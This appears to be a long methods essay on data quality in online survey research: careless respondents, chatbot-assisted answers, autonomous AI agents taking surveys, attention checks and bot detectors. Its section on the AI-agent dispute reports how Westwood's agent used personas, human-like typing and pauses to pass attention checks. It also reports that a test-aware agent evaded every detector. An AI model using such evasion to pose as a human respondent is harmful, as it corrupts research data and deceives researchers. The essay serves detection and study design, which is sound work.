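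Later evidence, such as Kay's 2025 study, is no more encouraging. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that 41% of respondents on Mechanical Turk failed at least one test for AI. They also note that the platform stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. The share of its respondents who answer at random now matters mainly to people reading existing studies, who should first check when the data were collected.

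### Prolific, vetted pools and panels

*Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compared five sources of participants by the percentage who responded meaningfully and the percentage who contributed only noise, which comes close to measuring ε. Participants from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks, follow instructions and remember what they had read than those from Mechanical Turk, Qualtrics (a survey company that also supplies respondents) or an undergraduate pool.

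In a newer and much larger comparison, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. Direct platforms, which recruit and manage their own participants, did best on nearly all measures of human data quality, marketplaces that combine many suppliers did worst, and hybrids came in between. These differences were several times larger than the effect of AI agents or AI-assisted answers. The direct platforms charged more per respondent but cost the least per respondent who met a quality threshold.

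By the sample-size rule from the previous section, a participant from a source with ε = 40% is worth about 40% as much as one from a source with ε = 5%, since (0.60/0.95)² ≈ 0.40. The cheaper source saves money only if it charges less than about 40% of the other's price per participant, and even then it shrinks the measured effect.

Prolific funded the Gordon study and employs its lead author, but university researchers using a different method found a similar ranking. Zhang and colleagues gave the same survey to people on seven platforms and to 211 people in person. Their most effective test flagged typing that was unusually fast or uniform, and pasting patterns that humans don't produce. The other four tests included hidden instructions and questions that reveal superhuman knowledge.

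| Source | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

These samples are small. The figure for Cint Theorem is compatible with anything from about 6% to 21%, so the order in the middle of the table could easily change. The tests are also designed to detect software, so a person who gives every rating at random but types normally would pass them. The table is more useful as a ranking than as a set of values for ε.

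Ordinary studies give some idea of what to expect on a good platform. *Beliefs about animal emotions are associated with self-reported consumer behaviors* (2026) had 387 eligible respondents from Prolific. Twenty (5%) failed at least one of three attention checks, and 24 more finished in less than half the median time. In *Reading between the whines*, also run on Prolific, one of 200 people failed any of four checks and five were too fast. *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life* asked 509 people on CloudResearch's Connect platform to type "fiSH" exactly as shown, and excluded the 69 (14%) who left it blank or got it wrong. A careful person whose phone corrects the capitals would fail that check, so the 14% rate doesn't mean that Connect has three times as many careless people as Prolific.

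Justin Sulik told the Association for Psychological Science that 5 to 10% of data are likely to be junk, depending on the platform, and that researchers have to accept this. Researchers can reduce this share by inviting back only people who passed the checks in an earlier study. In Cuskley and Sulik's experience, combining this with a vetting service cuts unusable data about another tenfold, which would bring ε below 1%. The drawbacks are an extra round of recruitment and a sample of unusually diligent people.

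Longer tasks lead to more careless responding. Cuskley and Sulik recommend 5 to 15 minutes for an online survey, with 20 as a reasonable maximum, because people speed up, write less and grow more careless towards the end of long questionnaires. Someone who asks Prolific participants to compare chatbot replies for an hour should initially expect well over 5% of them to be careless, at least in the last half hour.

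### How often people use a chatbot

AI-assisted answers are usually not random, so they need a separate estimate. The best evidence comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who reported in October 2026 what workers had asked ChatGPT while taking part in studies.

In an initial survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11.3% of those asked directly said they had used an AI tool to help complete a study. The others took part in a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true of them. Only some participants' lists include the sensitive statement, so the difference between the two groups' average counts shows what share of people it applies to without exposing anyone. This method gave 14.2%, and the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant.

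The researchers then collected Prolific records from 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had already donated their chat histories to an unrelated project. The records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. Timestamps showed that workers had messaged ChatGPT during 12,564 of these submissions (1.8%). A language model judged from those conversations whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially added to an answer. It agreed with a human coder on 88 of 100 test submissions.

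ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 submissions, or 1.0% (confidence interval 0.7% to 1.3%), but 68% of the workers had used it on a study at least once. The share of workers can be this much higher because the average worker had made about 1,700 submissions, and using ChatGPT on one of them was enough to be counted. Only 13.5% of workers had used it on 2% or more of their submissions.

Twenty-one workers, 5% of the total, made 64% of the assisted submissions, or more than 200 each. The other 387 workers averaged about seven each. Without the top 21, the overall rate would have been 0.4%.

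Workers often did most of an assisted submission themselves. In 40% of these submissions, the worker exchanged only one message with ChatGPT. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the time the study took. Workers used ChatGPT for more than essays. About 53% of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and 55% involved attitudes, preferences, evaluations or other personal responses, for which only the participant's own view is useful. Prolific offers an optional detector for AI-assisted answers, but it covers only open-ended questions.

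Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, compared with 99.7% of the rest. Among submissions that researchers had either paid for or rejected, Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 AI-assisted ones in studies whose instructions explicitly banned AI. Researchers had paid for all 60. A worker's approval rating is therefore almost useless for telling whether they use a chatbot. The rate of assistance did not rise detectably over the three years, but it was higher in longer and better-paid studies.

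The study covers one platform, one chatbot and people willing to share their data. About three quarters of these donors also used another AI service more than once a month. If donors used other services on studies as often as ChatGPT, and never used both on the same submission, the true rate would be 2%. Selecting weekly ChatGPT users should instead make the estimate too high, since more than a third of Prolific workers use ChatGPT less than weekly.

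Selection bias is harder to judge. Of the 2,884 people who qualified for the original project, 767 donated their chat histories, and 425 of those later supplied Prolific records. Those who dropped out at the second stage used ChatGPT about as much as those who stayed, but nobody can check the larger group who never donated. A few people accounted for most of the assistance, so missing some of them would matter. But even adding another 21 workers like the top 21 would raise the rate to only about 1.5%. The donors also had little reason to hide anything, because they handed over their chats months before anyone asked for their Prolific records.

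### Why estimates run from 0 to 35%

Sehgal and colleagues note that published estimates of AI assistance range from 0% to 35%. The estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. In Sehgal and colleagues' own data, 68% of workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it. Only the rate among submissions, or preferably among answers, can be used in a formula for bias.

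The task matters at least as much. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* cites an experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues in which up to 24% of crowdworkers used a language model even though the researchers had asked them not to. The task was to summarise scientific text, which is tedious for a person but easy for a chatbot. Lin's 2026 review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported use at nearly a third in text-heavy crowd work. Choosing between "agree" and "disagree" takes less effort than pasting the question into another window, so the same workers have much less reason to use a chatbot for it.

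Surveys give inconsistent estimates of AI use. In one 2024 Prolific sample, 34.3% said they had used AI on open-ended survey questions, more than double the figure from either version of Sehgal and colleagues' survey. Their survey probably underestimated use. About 63% of Prolific workers use ChatGPT weekly, and if these weekly users resemble the donors, 43% of the whole pool has used it on a study at least once. That is three times the estimate from the list experiment, which is supposed to remove the incentive to lie. People may forget one occasion among hundreds of studies, or may not count a quick question to ChatGPT as help.

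Indirect signs can also lead to overestimates. In a pilot study for the LLM Pollution article, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Many of the answers looked machine-written, and one mentioned not experiencing confusion "in the same way humans do". But people also copy text into a translator or paste in a draft they wrote elsewhere, so 45% is closer to an upper limit on LLM use than to an estimate of it.

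Even an accurate detector overestimates the rate of a rare behavior. Suppose 1% of submissions are AI-assisted, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 3% of purely human ones. It will flag about 3.9% of all submissions (0.95% correctly and 2.97% wrongly), so about three quarters of the flags will be wrong. A researcher who reports the flagged share as the rate of AI use will overstate that rate about fourfold. If 30% of submissions were AI-assisted, the same detector would flag 30.6%, and the error in the estimated rate would be negligible.

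For an ordinary Prolific study that consists mostly of ratings and choices, 1% careless respondents is a sensible planning assumption. For a skills test that a chatbot can pass, a better assumption is closer to the 9% that Asher and colleagues inferred from keystrokes. A study that asks for long written answers and does nothing to discourage AI use could have 20 to 35%.

### The dispute over AI agents

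*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) argues that software could soon complete online surveys with no human involved. Westwood built an AI agent and gave it a new invented identity for each survey, with an age, income, education level and home state. The agent remembered its earlier answers, paused for as long as such a person would need to read, and typed one letter at a time with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17. It also matched its answers to each persona's education, naming 95.5% of US state capitals correctly as postgraduates and 30% as people who had not finished high school.

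Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human. The experiments support this, even though the agent ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have surpassed. But the experiments don't show how many agents are taking surveys, and Westwood acknowledged that nobody had measured that precisely. The agent took Westwood's own surveys, whereas an agent earning money on a recruitment platform would also have to open an account and keep it. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, compared the first task to taking money from a piggy bank and the second to taking it from a bank vault.

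Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, thought the problem might extend further than Westwood suggested. They gave 39 Prolific participants a task that measures how fast people respond to a visual cue. Human reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses, vary more in conditions where they are slower on average, and depend partly on the previous trial. Several participants' data lacked some of these features and resembled simulated bot data.

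This is weak evidence. The researchers generated their "bot" data from a bell curve rather than having an actual agent take the test, so the comparison shows only that some participants' times looked like a bell curve. They also had no group of verified humans to show how often real people produce such patterns. A few odd cases are to be expected when checking 39 people for three signs, and the signs did not all appear in the same people.

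Westwood and Frederick replied by auditing one platform, using typing speed and pasting to identify AI. The audit found the 4.4% rate of AI assistance discussed earlier, which is weak evidence about autonomous agents. Rothschild and colleagues also complained that Westwood had withheld the agent's code, which prevents others from testing the central claim. They argued that an agent on Prolific or CloudResearch would need to build a credible history while the platform tracked its device and behaviour across many surveys.

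Gordon and colleagues used software to estimate how many respondents were AI agents. It flagged 11 to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform they tested. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the software had earlier caught all 125 surveys that AI agents completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that humans completed. But a detector that wrongly flags 2% of humans would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of the 124, so the flags on the other platforms could all be false alarms. Missed agents are a greater concern, because the test used only five kinds of agent, one of which Prolific had built itself.

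Westwood, who had declined an invitation to collaborate on the study, told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders cannot verify it because the company has not released the tool. Both points are fair, but the flagged respondents' behavior on Mechanical Turk is still informative. They were inconsistent and understood little, whereas the chatbots that Gordon's team tested on the same survey outperformed humans on nearly every measure. The flagged responses probably came from the crude scripts that have troubled online surveys for years. In data analysis, they count as random respondents and are included in ε.

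The experiments by Zhang and colleagues don't depend on Prolific's tool. Only three of 200 Prolific respondents failed the typing test, which no in-person participant failed. This is consistent with a rate of about 1%. The team also added instructions to Westwood's prompt to help agents escape detection, but the tests still caught every agent that worked without human help. Six agents that outside experts designed without seeing the survey did no better. An agent whose designer had full knowledge of the tests and could practise on them was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run in a survey that paid $1.

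Someone who takes surveys for money has no reason to use an agent that loses $5 on each one. This is the strongest reason to believe the low counts, but it may not last, because it depends on the price of running a model and on researchers keeping their tests secret. It also doesn't apply to someone willing to pay to change a poll's result, a possibility Westwood takes seriously. As of late 2026, 1% is a reasonable allowance for agents on a platform that verifies its participants.

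### In-person participants and contracted annotators

In-person studies exclude duplicate accounts and agents, but some participants still don't read carefully. Cuskley and Sulik cite in-person studies in which 14 to 18% of motivated or monitored participants failed an attention check, as did 28% of unmotivated ones. These checks typically bury an instruction in a block of text, and people who skip the text may still answer the actual questions properly. The share who answer randomly is therefore probably well below the failure rate, which is why the starting value above is 5%. Zhang and colleagues discarded certain AI tests as uninformative because more than 16% of the people they surveyed in person failed them. If they had used those tests online without an in-person comparison, they might have mistaken the failures for evidence of many bots.

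Researchers can't assume that students will pay attention either. In the comparison by Douglas and colleagues, undergraduates did worse than participants from Prolific. An undergraduate who needs course credit may have less reason to concentrate than a worker who wants to keep their account on the platform.

None of these platform comparisons include contracted annotators, who produce many of the preference labels that AI developers use. They might do better than online participants, because an employer can train them, check their work and dismiss them. They might also do worse, because they may judge long replies for hours a day, and carelessness grows with the length of a task. Applying Prolific's 5% to them would therefore be a guess. A developer can estimate the noise by having the same annotators judge some comparisons twice. A reader without such data can only try several values of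 ε, and should be wary of any conclusion that holds at ε = 0 but fails at 30%.

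## Choosing checks before the data are collected

Every check removes some attentive people along with careless ones, so its value depends on how many participants are careless. Suppose 20% of 1,000 participants are careless, and a check catches 70% of them while also flagging 5% of attentive people. It removes 140 careless participants and 40 attentive ones, so 22% of those removed are attentive. Of the 820 people who remain, 60 (7%) are careless.

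On a platform where only 5% are careless, the same check removes more attentive people (about 48) than careless ones (35). If careless people answer at random, the sample-size rule given earlier makes the full sample equivalent to about 900 attentive people and the screened one to about 890, so the check slightly reduces statistical power. When 20% are careless, the check raises the equivalent number from 640 to about 700. Screening a good sample won't make a small study more powerful, but it can still be sensible because even a few careless people can create false correlations or inflate rare answers.

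### Recruitment, pay and practice questions

Choosing better participants improves data quality more than any check for bad ones. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) describes a project that collected people's judgements of fairness to train AI. Of the first 500 responses from Mechanical Turk, 140 (28%) were acceptable. A stricter filter on workers raised the share to 65%, and Prolific's data were better still.

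*The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends inviting back only people who did well in a previous study. This gives cleaner data, and the screening cannot make the groups differ because it is finished before participants learn which group they are in.

Eligibility rules should stay hidden where possible, because a study that advertises for nurses will attract people who falsely claim to be nurses. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) used Prolific's private filters for this reason. SCOOTER is a procedure for testing whether people notice edits to photographs that fool an image-recognition model. Many of the edits change colours, so participants need normal colour vision. Everyone invited had told Prolific they were not colour-blind, but 104 of 599 failed a short colour-vision test, some apparently because they weren't paying attention.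 Filters based on self-reports therefore still need checking.

Fair pay gives people a reason to stay, but Sehgal and colleagues found more chatbot use in better-paid studies, so higher pay alone does not ensure honest work. A bonus for correct answers rewards effort more directly. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) asked people to predict a missing contract term, paid them about $12 an hour, and raffled two $100 gift cards among those who answered correctly. Such a bonus also gives people a reason to ask a chatbot. Accuracy bonuses make little sense for preference labels, which have no correct answer, and paying annotators for agreeing with each other would encourage them to guess the majority view.

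Respondents are more careless in longer sessions, so four 15-minute labelling sessions are safer than one hour-long session. SCOOTER takes about 18 minutes and pays participants £2.70. It also pays people who fail its checks, from 10p for the colour test to £1.73 for the main task. The whole study costs about £215 for 50 usable participants.

Practice questions catch people who have misunderstood the task. SCOOTER shows participants six pairs of photographs, each with one altered photograph, and they must identify it in at least five pairs. Someone guessing would pass 11% of the time. Practice questions also test skill, however, so in an uplift trial a hard practice test would exclude the novices the trial is meant to study.

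It is better to test whether participants understand the instructions than how well they do the task, to explain any mistake, and to allow a second attempt. In a study like Hong and Roth's, where participants had to predict a robot's answer instead of giving their own, a good practice item would show a robot that is obviously wrong about something. Participants who enter their own view will get it wrong and can learn why before the real questions begin.

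### Attention checks

| Check | Catches | Misses | Wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice question | People who misunderstood the task | People who lose interest later | Slow learners, people with little skill |
| Plain instruction, such as "choose 'slightly disagree'" | Random clicking, most straightlining | People who read without thinking; much software | People who slip once |
| Instruction buried in a paragraph | Skimming | People who read the paragraph and rush the rest | People who skip introductions but read questions |
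| Absurd statement | Random clicking, a habit of agreeing | A habit of disagreeing | People who joke or interpret it loosely |
| Question about the treatment | People who skipped the treatment | Carelessness elsewhere | People with poor memories |
| Repeated question | Random answers | Fixed habits, such as always agreeing | People who are unsure |
| Comparison with an obvious winner | Half of random clicking | People who notice only glaring faults | People who don't take the item seriously |
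| Minimum time | Rushing | People who get distracted, then guess | Fast readers |
| Typing and pasting record | Pasted text, some software | Careless ratings and choices | People who use a translator or draft elsewhere |

A random clicker passes one five-option instructed item 20% of the time and two such items 4% of the time. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey on which tasks people would hand to AI agents, used two of these items and excluded anyone who failed either. If attentive people fail 3% of items, that rule removes 96% of random clickers and 6% of attentive people. Excluding only people who fail both would keep nearly all attentive people, but also 36% of random clickers.

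A check's wording strongly affects how many people fail it. In Morning Consult's *Using Effective Attention Checks in Surveys*, failure rates for different checks in the same survey ranged from under 1% to well over 50%. Researchers who write their own checks seldom know in advance how many people will fail them. They could instead choose from the open repository of over 660 items described in the Psychonomic Society's *Out-thinking sub-optimal survey responders*.

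A buried instruction might tell respondents to ignore a question about hobbies and tick "other". According to SurveyEngine's *The science of attention checks*, people who meet such a trick may suspect more of them and think harder about later questions, which changes their answers to complex reasoning problems. A study of how well ordinary users catch a chatbot's errors should therefore avoid buried instructions, because they would teach participants to look for traps.

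Attentive people occasionally fail checks that use absurd statements, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". Curran and Hauser (2019) had two samples of people talk through their answers to such items aloud, and found that some people who gave a supposedly impossible answer had a valid reason for it. This happened much more often on some items than others. For example, someone who is paid every two weeks might agree with that part of the leprechaun statement. A think-aloud pilot with a handful of people is a cheap way to find the bad items, and excluding people only after several failures limits the harm from any that remain.

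*Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether these checks remove thoughtless answers. Four laboratories had run 20 experiments five times each on online panels between 2015 and 2019, with an attention check after each experiment. One laboratory had deleted the data from people who failed, which left 66 data collections and 194,433 respondents, 40% of whom had failed.

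If the people who failed had all been answering at random, the treatments would have had no effect on them. The average effect was 0.06 among those who passed and 0.02 among those who failed. In 22 of the 66 collections, those who failed showed a significant effect in the expected direction, and in five they showed one in the opposite direction. If those who failed were a mixture of people answering at random and people as attentive as those who passed, about a third of them were attentive. A standard exclusion rule would then discard usable answers from about 26,000 people.

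Excluding respondents who failed the checks hardly changed which effects were significant. Of the 66 effects, 57 were significant both with everyone included and with only those who passed; two gained significance and two lost it. The larger effects among those who passed roughly made up for the smaller sample.

The type of check mattered more. The treatment effect differed by 0.04 between people who passed and people who failed checks with plain instructions. There was no difference for checks with buried instructions, and no reliable difference when people were asked whether their data deserved to be used. The largest difference, 0.08, came from questions about what the treatment had said, but that figure should be treated with caution because whether someone can answer such a question may depend on which treatment they got.

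### Why a late check can bias an experiment

Suppose researchers randomly give half their participants a long explanation of a model's answer, and the explanation has no effect on their accuracy. Each group contains 100 keen people who score 80% and 100 less keen people who score 60%, so both groups average 70%.

Participants take an attention check at the end. Everyone in the group without explanations passes. In the other group, 40 of the less motivated participants fail because the long text has tired them, although fatigue did not make their answers to the actual questions any worse. After the researchers exclude those 40, the explanation group has 100 people scoring 80% and 60 scoring 60%, an average of 72.5%. The group without explanations still averages 70%. The explanations did not improve anyone's answers, but the exclusion makes them appear to raise the average by 2.5 points.

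The bias arises because the treatment influenced who failed the check. Equal failure rates would not rule it out, since the treatment might make less able readers fail in one group and impatient readers fail in the other. If the check had come before random assignment, those who failed would have left before the groups were formed, and chance alone would have decided who was in each group.

An early check cannot identify people who later skip the explanation; only a question asked after the explanation can. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* distinguishes this failure to receive the treatment from careless answering. Researchers may well want to ask such a question, but the main analysis should still include everyone they assigned. The result will be smaller than the effect on careful readers, but it will be a valid estimate of the effect of giving explanations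 to people like these.

Researchers also have to fix the exclusion rules before anyone sees the results. With three optional checks, a researcher can analyse the data in eight ways, by using or ignoring each one. Picking the most favourable of the eight results makes a false positive more likely than the nominal 5%. Reporting the result with and without the exclusions lets readers see how much the exclusions change it. If the effect appears only after exclusions, and the check came after the treatment, I'd be inclined to believe the unscreened result.

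### Repeated items and items with known answers

Attentive people are not very consistent about matters of taste, so repeating such a question is an unreliable test of attention. In Clayton and colleagues' surveys, people who had passed an attention check repeated their own choice only 77% of the time. At that rate, if 20 of 100 participants click at random and researchers exclude anyone whose two answers to a two-option question differ, they will exclude about 10 of the random clickers and 18 of the attentive people.

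*Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (2020) found something similar in a preference test of animated characters. Of 72 participants, 69 passed every check on whether they were following the sound and picture, but 32 failed at least one of two checks that used the same video twice. Failure rates on these two checks did not differ significantly between participants supervised in a laboratory and those online, which suggests that the checks were hard or confusing. Repeated judgements are better for estimating how noisy the labels are than for deciding whom to exclude.

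Repeated questions about facts work better because facts, unlike opinions, rarely change during a survey. A survey can ask for someone's age at the start and date of birth at the end, or compare their age with the number of years they say they have lived at their address, as WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* suggests.

Researchers can also hide items with known answers among the real ones. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of wishes about AI, and one pair set a real wish against preventing AI "from turning all humans into pineapples overnight". Unlike an instruction to tick a box, such an item checks attention to the task itself. But a random clicker gets a two-option item right half the time, so it takes five such items to reduce the chance of passing them all to about 3%. The wrong option must also be one that no reasonable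 person would prefer. A short reply is unsuitable, for example, because some people like short replies.

### Pew's test of three screening methods

In the survey of 11,114 Americans, 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Mercer tested three ways to remove such respondents, using each separately and comparing the results.

The trap questions asked about four virtually impossible things, including payments from a railroad agency that closed in 1920, and flagged anyone who claimed at least one. Sentry, a system that CloudResearch sells, asks a few questions before the survey and examines the participant's device and location. It normally turns away people who fail, but for this test it let them through and recorded the result. Voter-file matching kept only people whose names and addresses, collected in the survey, could be found in a commercial database of registered voters.

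Mercer had no way of knowing who was careless, so the test used three signs of bad data. The first was the share of people who said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. The second was the share who gave a useless answer, such as "Pizza", when asked what politicians should know about their situation. The third was how much support an option gained, on average across 13 questions, from appearing at the top of the list.

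| | No screening | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a useless written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Gain from being listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

The first measure was biased in favor of the trap questions, because they select people for saying yes. On the other two measures, the trap questions did about as well as Sentry while removing far fewer people. The sample that passed them must have included many people whom Sentry rejected, yet its data were about as good, so many of Sentry's rejections were probably unnecessary. Of the people who failed Sentry, 70% had given a problematic written answer.

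Voter-file matching made the data worse because it mostly removed good respondents. Just over half the sample declined to give a name and address, and only 3% of these people said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give them. Careful respondents were apparently more wary of sharing their address. The matching step then failed to remove the bad respondents who had agreed, some of whom gave details that matched a real voter, though the details may have been someone else's. Matching also removed honest people who had never registered to vote.

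Removing bogus respondents does not always make an estimate more accurate, because it can expose another error. Before screening, the election survey had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48%, within 2 points of the true share for each. Harris led by 3 points after screening with trap questions, 6 with Sentry and 7 with voter-file matching, although Trump had won. Bogus respondents disproportionately claimed to have voted for Trump, which had hidden how far the genuine respondents leaned towards Harris compared with actual voters. Mercer doubts that such people are always Republican, since in an earlier study they claimed to have voted for Joe Biden, and suggests that they just name the winner.

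In AI studies, a trap question works better if it asks about an impossible experience than if it asks about an invented chatbot. There are so many real chatbots that an honest respondent might mistake the invented name for one they have used.

### Timing, and SCOOTER as a worked example

Very fast answers are a good sign of inattention, but Rettig and Blom (2024) note that researchers have struggled to find a cutoff that separates attentive people from inattentive ones. In SCOOTER, the faster participants tended to do better. A sensible cutoff is therefore a time too short for almost anyone to read the text. Most adults take about two minutes to read two chatbot replies totalling 500 words, so a choice made in 10 seconds cannot rest on a full reading, but one made in 70 seconds might come from a quick reader who spotted a serious mistake. Times for each page are more useful than a total,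 because a long phone call during one page can raise the total enough to hide rushing on the others.

The SCOOTER procedure combines several checks. After the colour-vision test and the practice pairs, each participant rates 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". Six checks are mixed in with these photographs. Three are grossly distorted images, which participants fail if they rate them above "probably modified", and three are photographs with a written instruction to choose a particular option. Fazlija and colleagues exclude anyone who fails at least two of the six, and tell participants this in advance.

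Someone clicking at random has a 40% chance of passing each distorted image and a 20% chance of passing each instruction. With six checks and one mistake allowed, they pass less than 1% of the time. If attentive people fail 3% of checks, this rule excludes about 1% of them, while allowing no mistakes would exclude 17%. With only two checks, allowing one mistake would let many random clickers through.

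All six checks come in the first three quarters of the images, so that tired people don't fail them. This leaves the last quarter, when carelessness is most likely, without any checks.

For future studies, Fazlija and colleagues also suggest flagging people who average 2.5 seconds or less per image, or who choose the same option at least 11 times in a row. They set these thresholds at the most extreme 1% of their own participants. The rule about repeated answers catches straightliners, but it would almost never catch someone clicking at random among five options, who will rarely choose the same one even six times in a row. It is therefore better used alongside the six checks than instead of them.

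Across six experiments, 346 of the 599 people invited supplied usable ratings. Only 25 people failed the attention checks, while about 220 failed the colour test or the practice pairs. The practice pairs removed people who were bad at seeing the alterations, which matters for the conclusion that people can easily see them.

The objection does not overturn the result. For the method whose edits were hardest to spot, participants rated real photographs 1.1 points higher than altered ones. That experiment kept 50 people and excluded 44 for failing a check. If all 44 had seen no difference, the average gap across all 94 would still have been about 0.6, well above the 0.2 that the researchers had decided to treat as negligible. Researchers can run the same calculation for any study with heavy exclusions.

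### Checks for software

Ordinary attention checks are poor at detecting AI agents, which tend to follow instructions well. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports a test of Prolific's own software and six other methods on surveys completed by AI agents and by 125 people. Prolific's software caught all 125 agent-completed surveys.

| Method | Agent runs caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
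| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 0% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse movements | 94% | 4% |
| Questions that people should not be able to answer | 47% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% |

The people in this test had Prolific's highest approval ratings, yet 14% of them failed the attention checks, so the false-alarm rates might be higher among ordinary participants. When agents are rare, these checks can flag more people than agents. If 10 of 1,000 respondents are agents, tracking mouse movements will catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 40 people. The visual illusions will catch all 10 but wrongly flag nearly 290 people.

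Checks that use moving images work better. Celebi and colleagues compared online participants with 240 runs by AI agents and with people in a laboratory. In one of their checks, described in Survey Data Quality Lab's *Data Quality Hub*, the participant has to type four numbers shown one after another in a short video. Arbel and Hoffman report that 98% of Prolific respondents passed, compared with only 17% of the agent runs. If 10 of 1,000 respondents were agents, this check would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 20 people. Failing it is therefore a reason to look at a respondent's other answers, but not enough to reject the respondent. Passing is also weak evidence that a respondent is human, because some agents passed.

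*Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) describes a similar check, in which people read a number from a moving image. On Prolific, 181 of 182 managers read it correctly. In a supervised setting, everyone did, and the test did not make them slower or less accurate on the rest of the survey. Any visual check will exclude some people with poor eyesight, so a study needs another way for them to take part.

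Adding more checks catches more software but also wrongly flags more people. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) describes a survey with 18 checks, 16 of which people or agents could pass or fail. If each of the 16 wrongly flagged 2% of people, independently of the others, 28% of people would fail at least one. Flagging only those who fail at least two would reduce the share wrongly flagged to 4%.

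Other checks look for respondents who get help from a chatbot. Prolific's optional detector watches for behavior such as pasting text and switching tabs, and had a false-alarm rate of 0.6% in the company's own tests. Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* warns that the detector unfairly flags people whose task requires outside sources, so it is unsuitable for an uplift trial in which both groups may search the internet.

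A much simpler method is to ask participants which chatbots, if any, they used. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends this question because it takes almost no effort to add and worked surprisingly well. Browser agents that completed the same surveys did not consistently identify themselves as AI. People are more likely to answer truthfully if they are told that their answer won't affect their pay.

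Checks for duplicate accounts compare IP addresses, devices and locations. They can flag two honest people who share a flat or an office. WU Vienna's guide also warns that collecting IP addresses may raise problems under EU data protection law.

Some platforms now offer guarantees. According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, researchers receive double the cost of any submission from an AI agent, as credit for future studies. Prolific pays only when its own bot check gives the submission the lowest authenticity rating. It doesn't pay for a "mixed" rating, for an agent that the check misses but the researcher spots by other means, or for a person who pastes answers from a chatbot. Studies whose participants need assistive technology should not use the check, because it may mistake those participants for software. The guarantee only promises compensation, so a paper that cites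 it as evidence of human data is relying on the bot check, whose workings Prolific keeps partly secret.

Keeping such checks secret makes them harder to evade but also harder for outsiders to verify, which was Westwood's complaint. CloudResearch's *Bot Olympics* describes one way to address this. The company mixes 500 verified people with 500 AI agents in a live survey, detection tools try to tell them apart, and a team at MIT judges and publishes the results, including the false alarms. The contest runs every three months because a tool that catches every agent one month may miss a new one the next. Researchers who rely on a bot check should also report when it was last tested and against which agents.

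## Finding random respondents in data already collected

Researchers who ran no attention checks, or who are reanalysing someone else's study, have only the answers and perhaps the response times. From these they can estimate reasonably well how many participants answered at random, but they can seldom be sure whether a particular person did.

### Simple indices

Researchers usually start with an index, a single number computed from each participant's answers. They treat a participant as careless if that number falls beyond a cut-off.

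| Index | What it measures | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | Average seconds per question | Rushing | People who get distracted, then guess |
| Longest run | Most identical answers in a row | Straightlining | Random clicking, alternating patterns |
| Self-consistency | How well a person's answers to related items agree | Random clicking | Straightlining, if all items point the same way |
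| Distance from typical answers | How unusual a person's combination of answers is | Answers scattered over the whole scale | Random clicking near the midpoint |

Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* that no single index finds every kind of carelessness. Researchers therefore usually combine several.

Self-consistency checks require items whose answers should be related, so *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) recommends building some redundancy into questionnaires. Kay, for example, used pairs of contradictory statements, which careful people rate in opposite ways. The two sets of ratings were positively correlated for 48% of participants in the unfiltered Mechanical Turk sample and 43% in the sample with good approval ratings, but for only 1% on Connect and nobody on Prolific.

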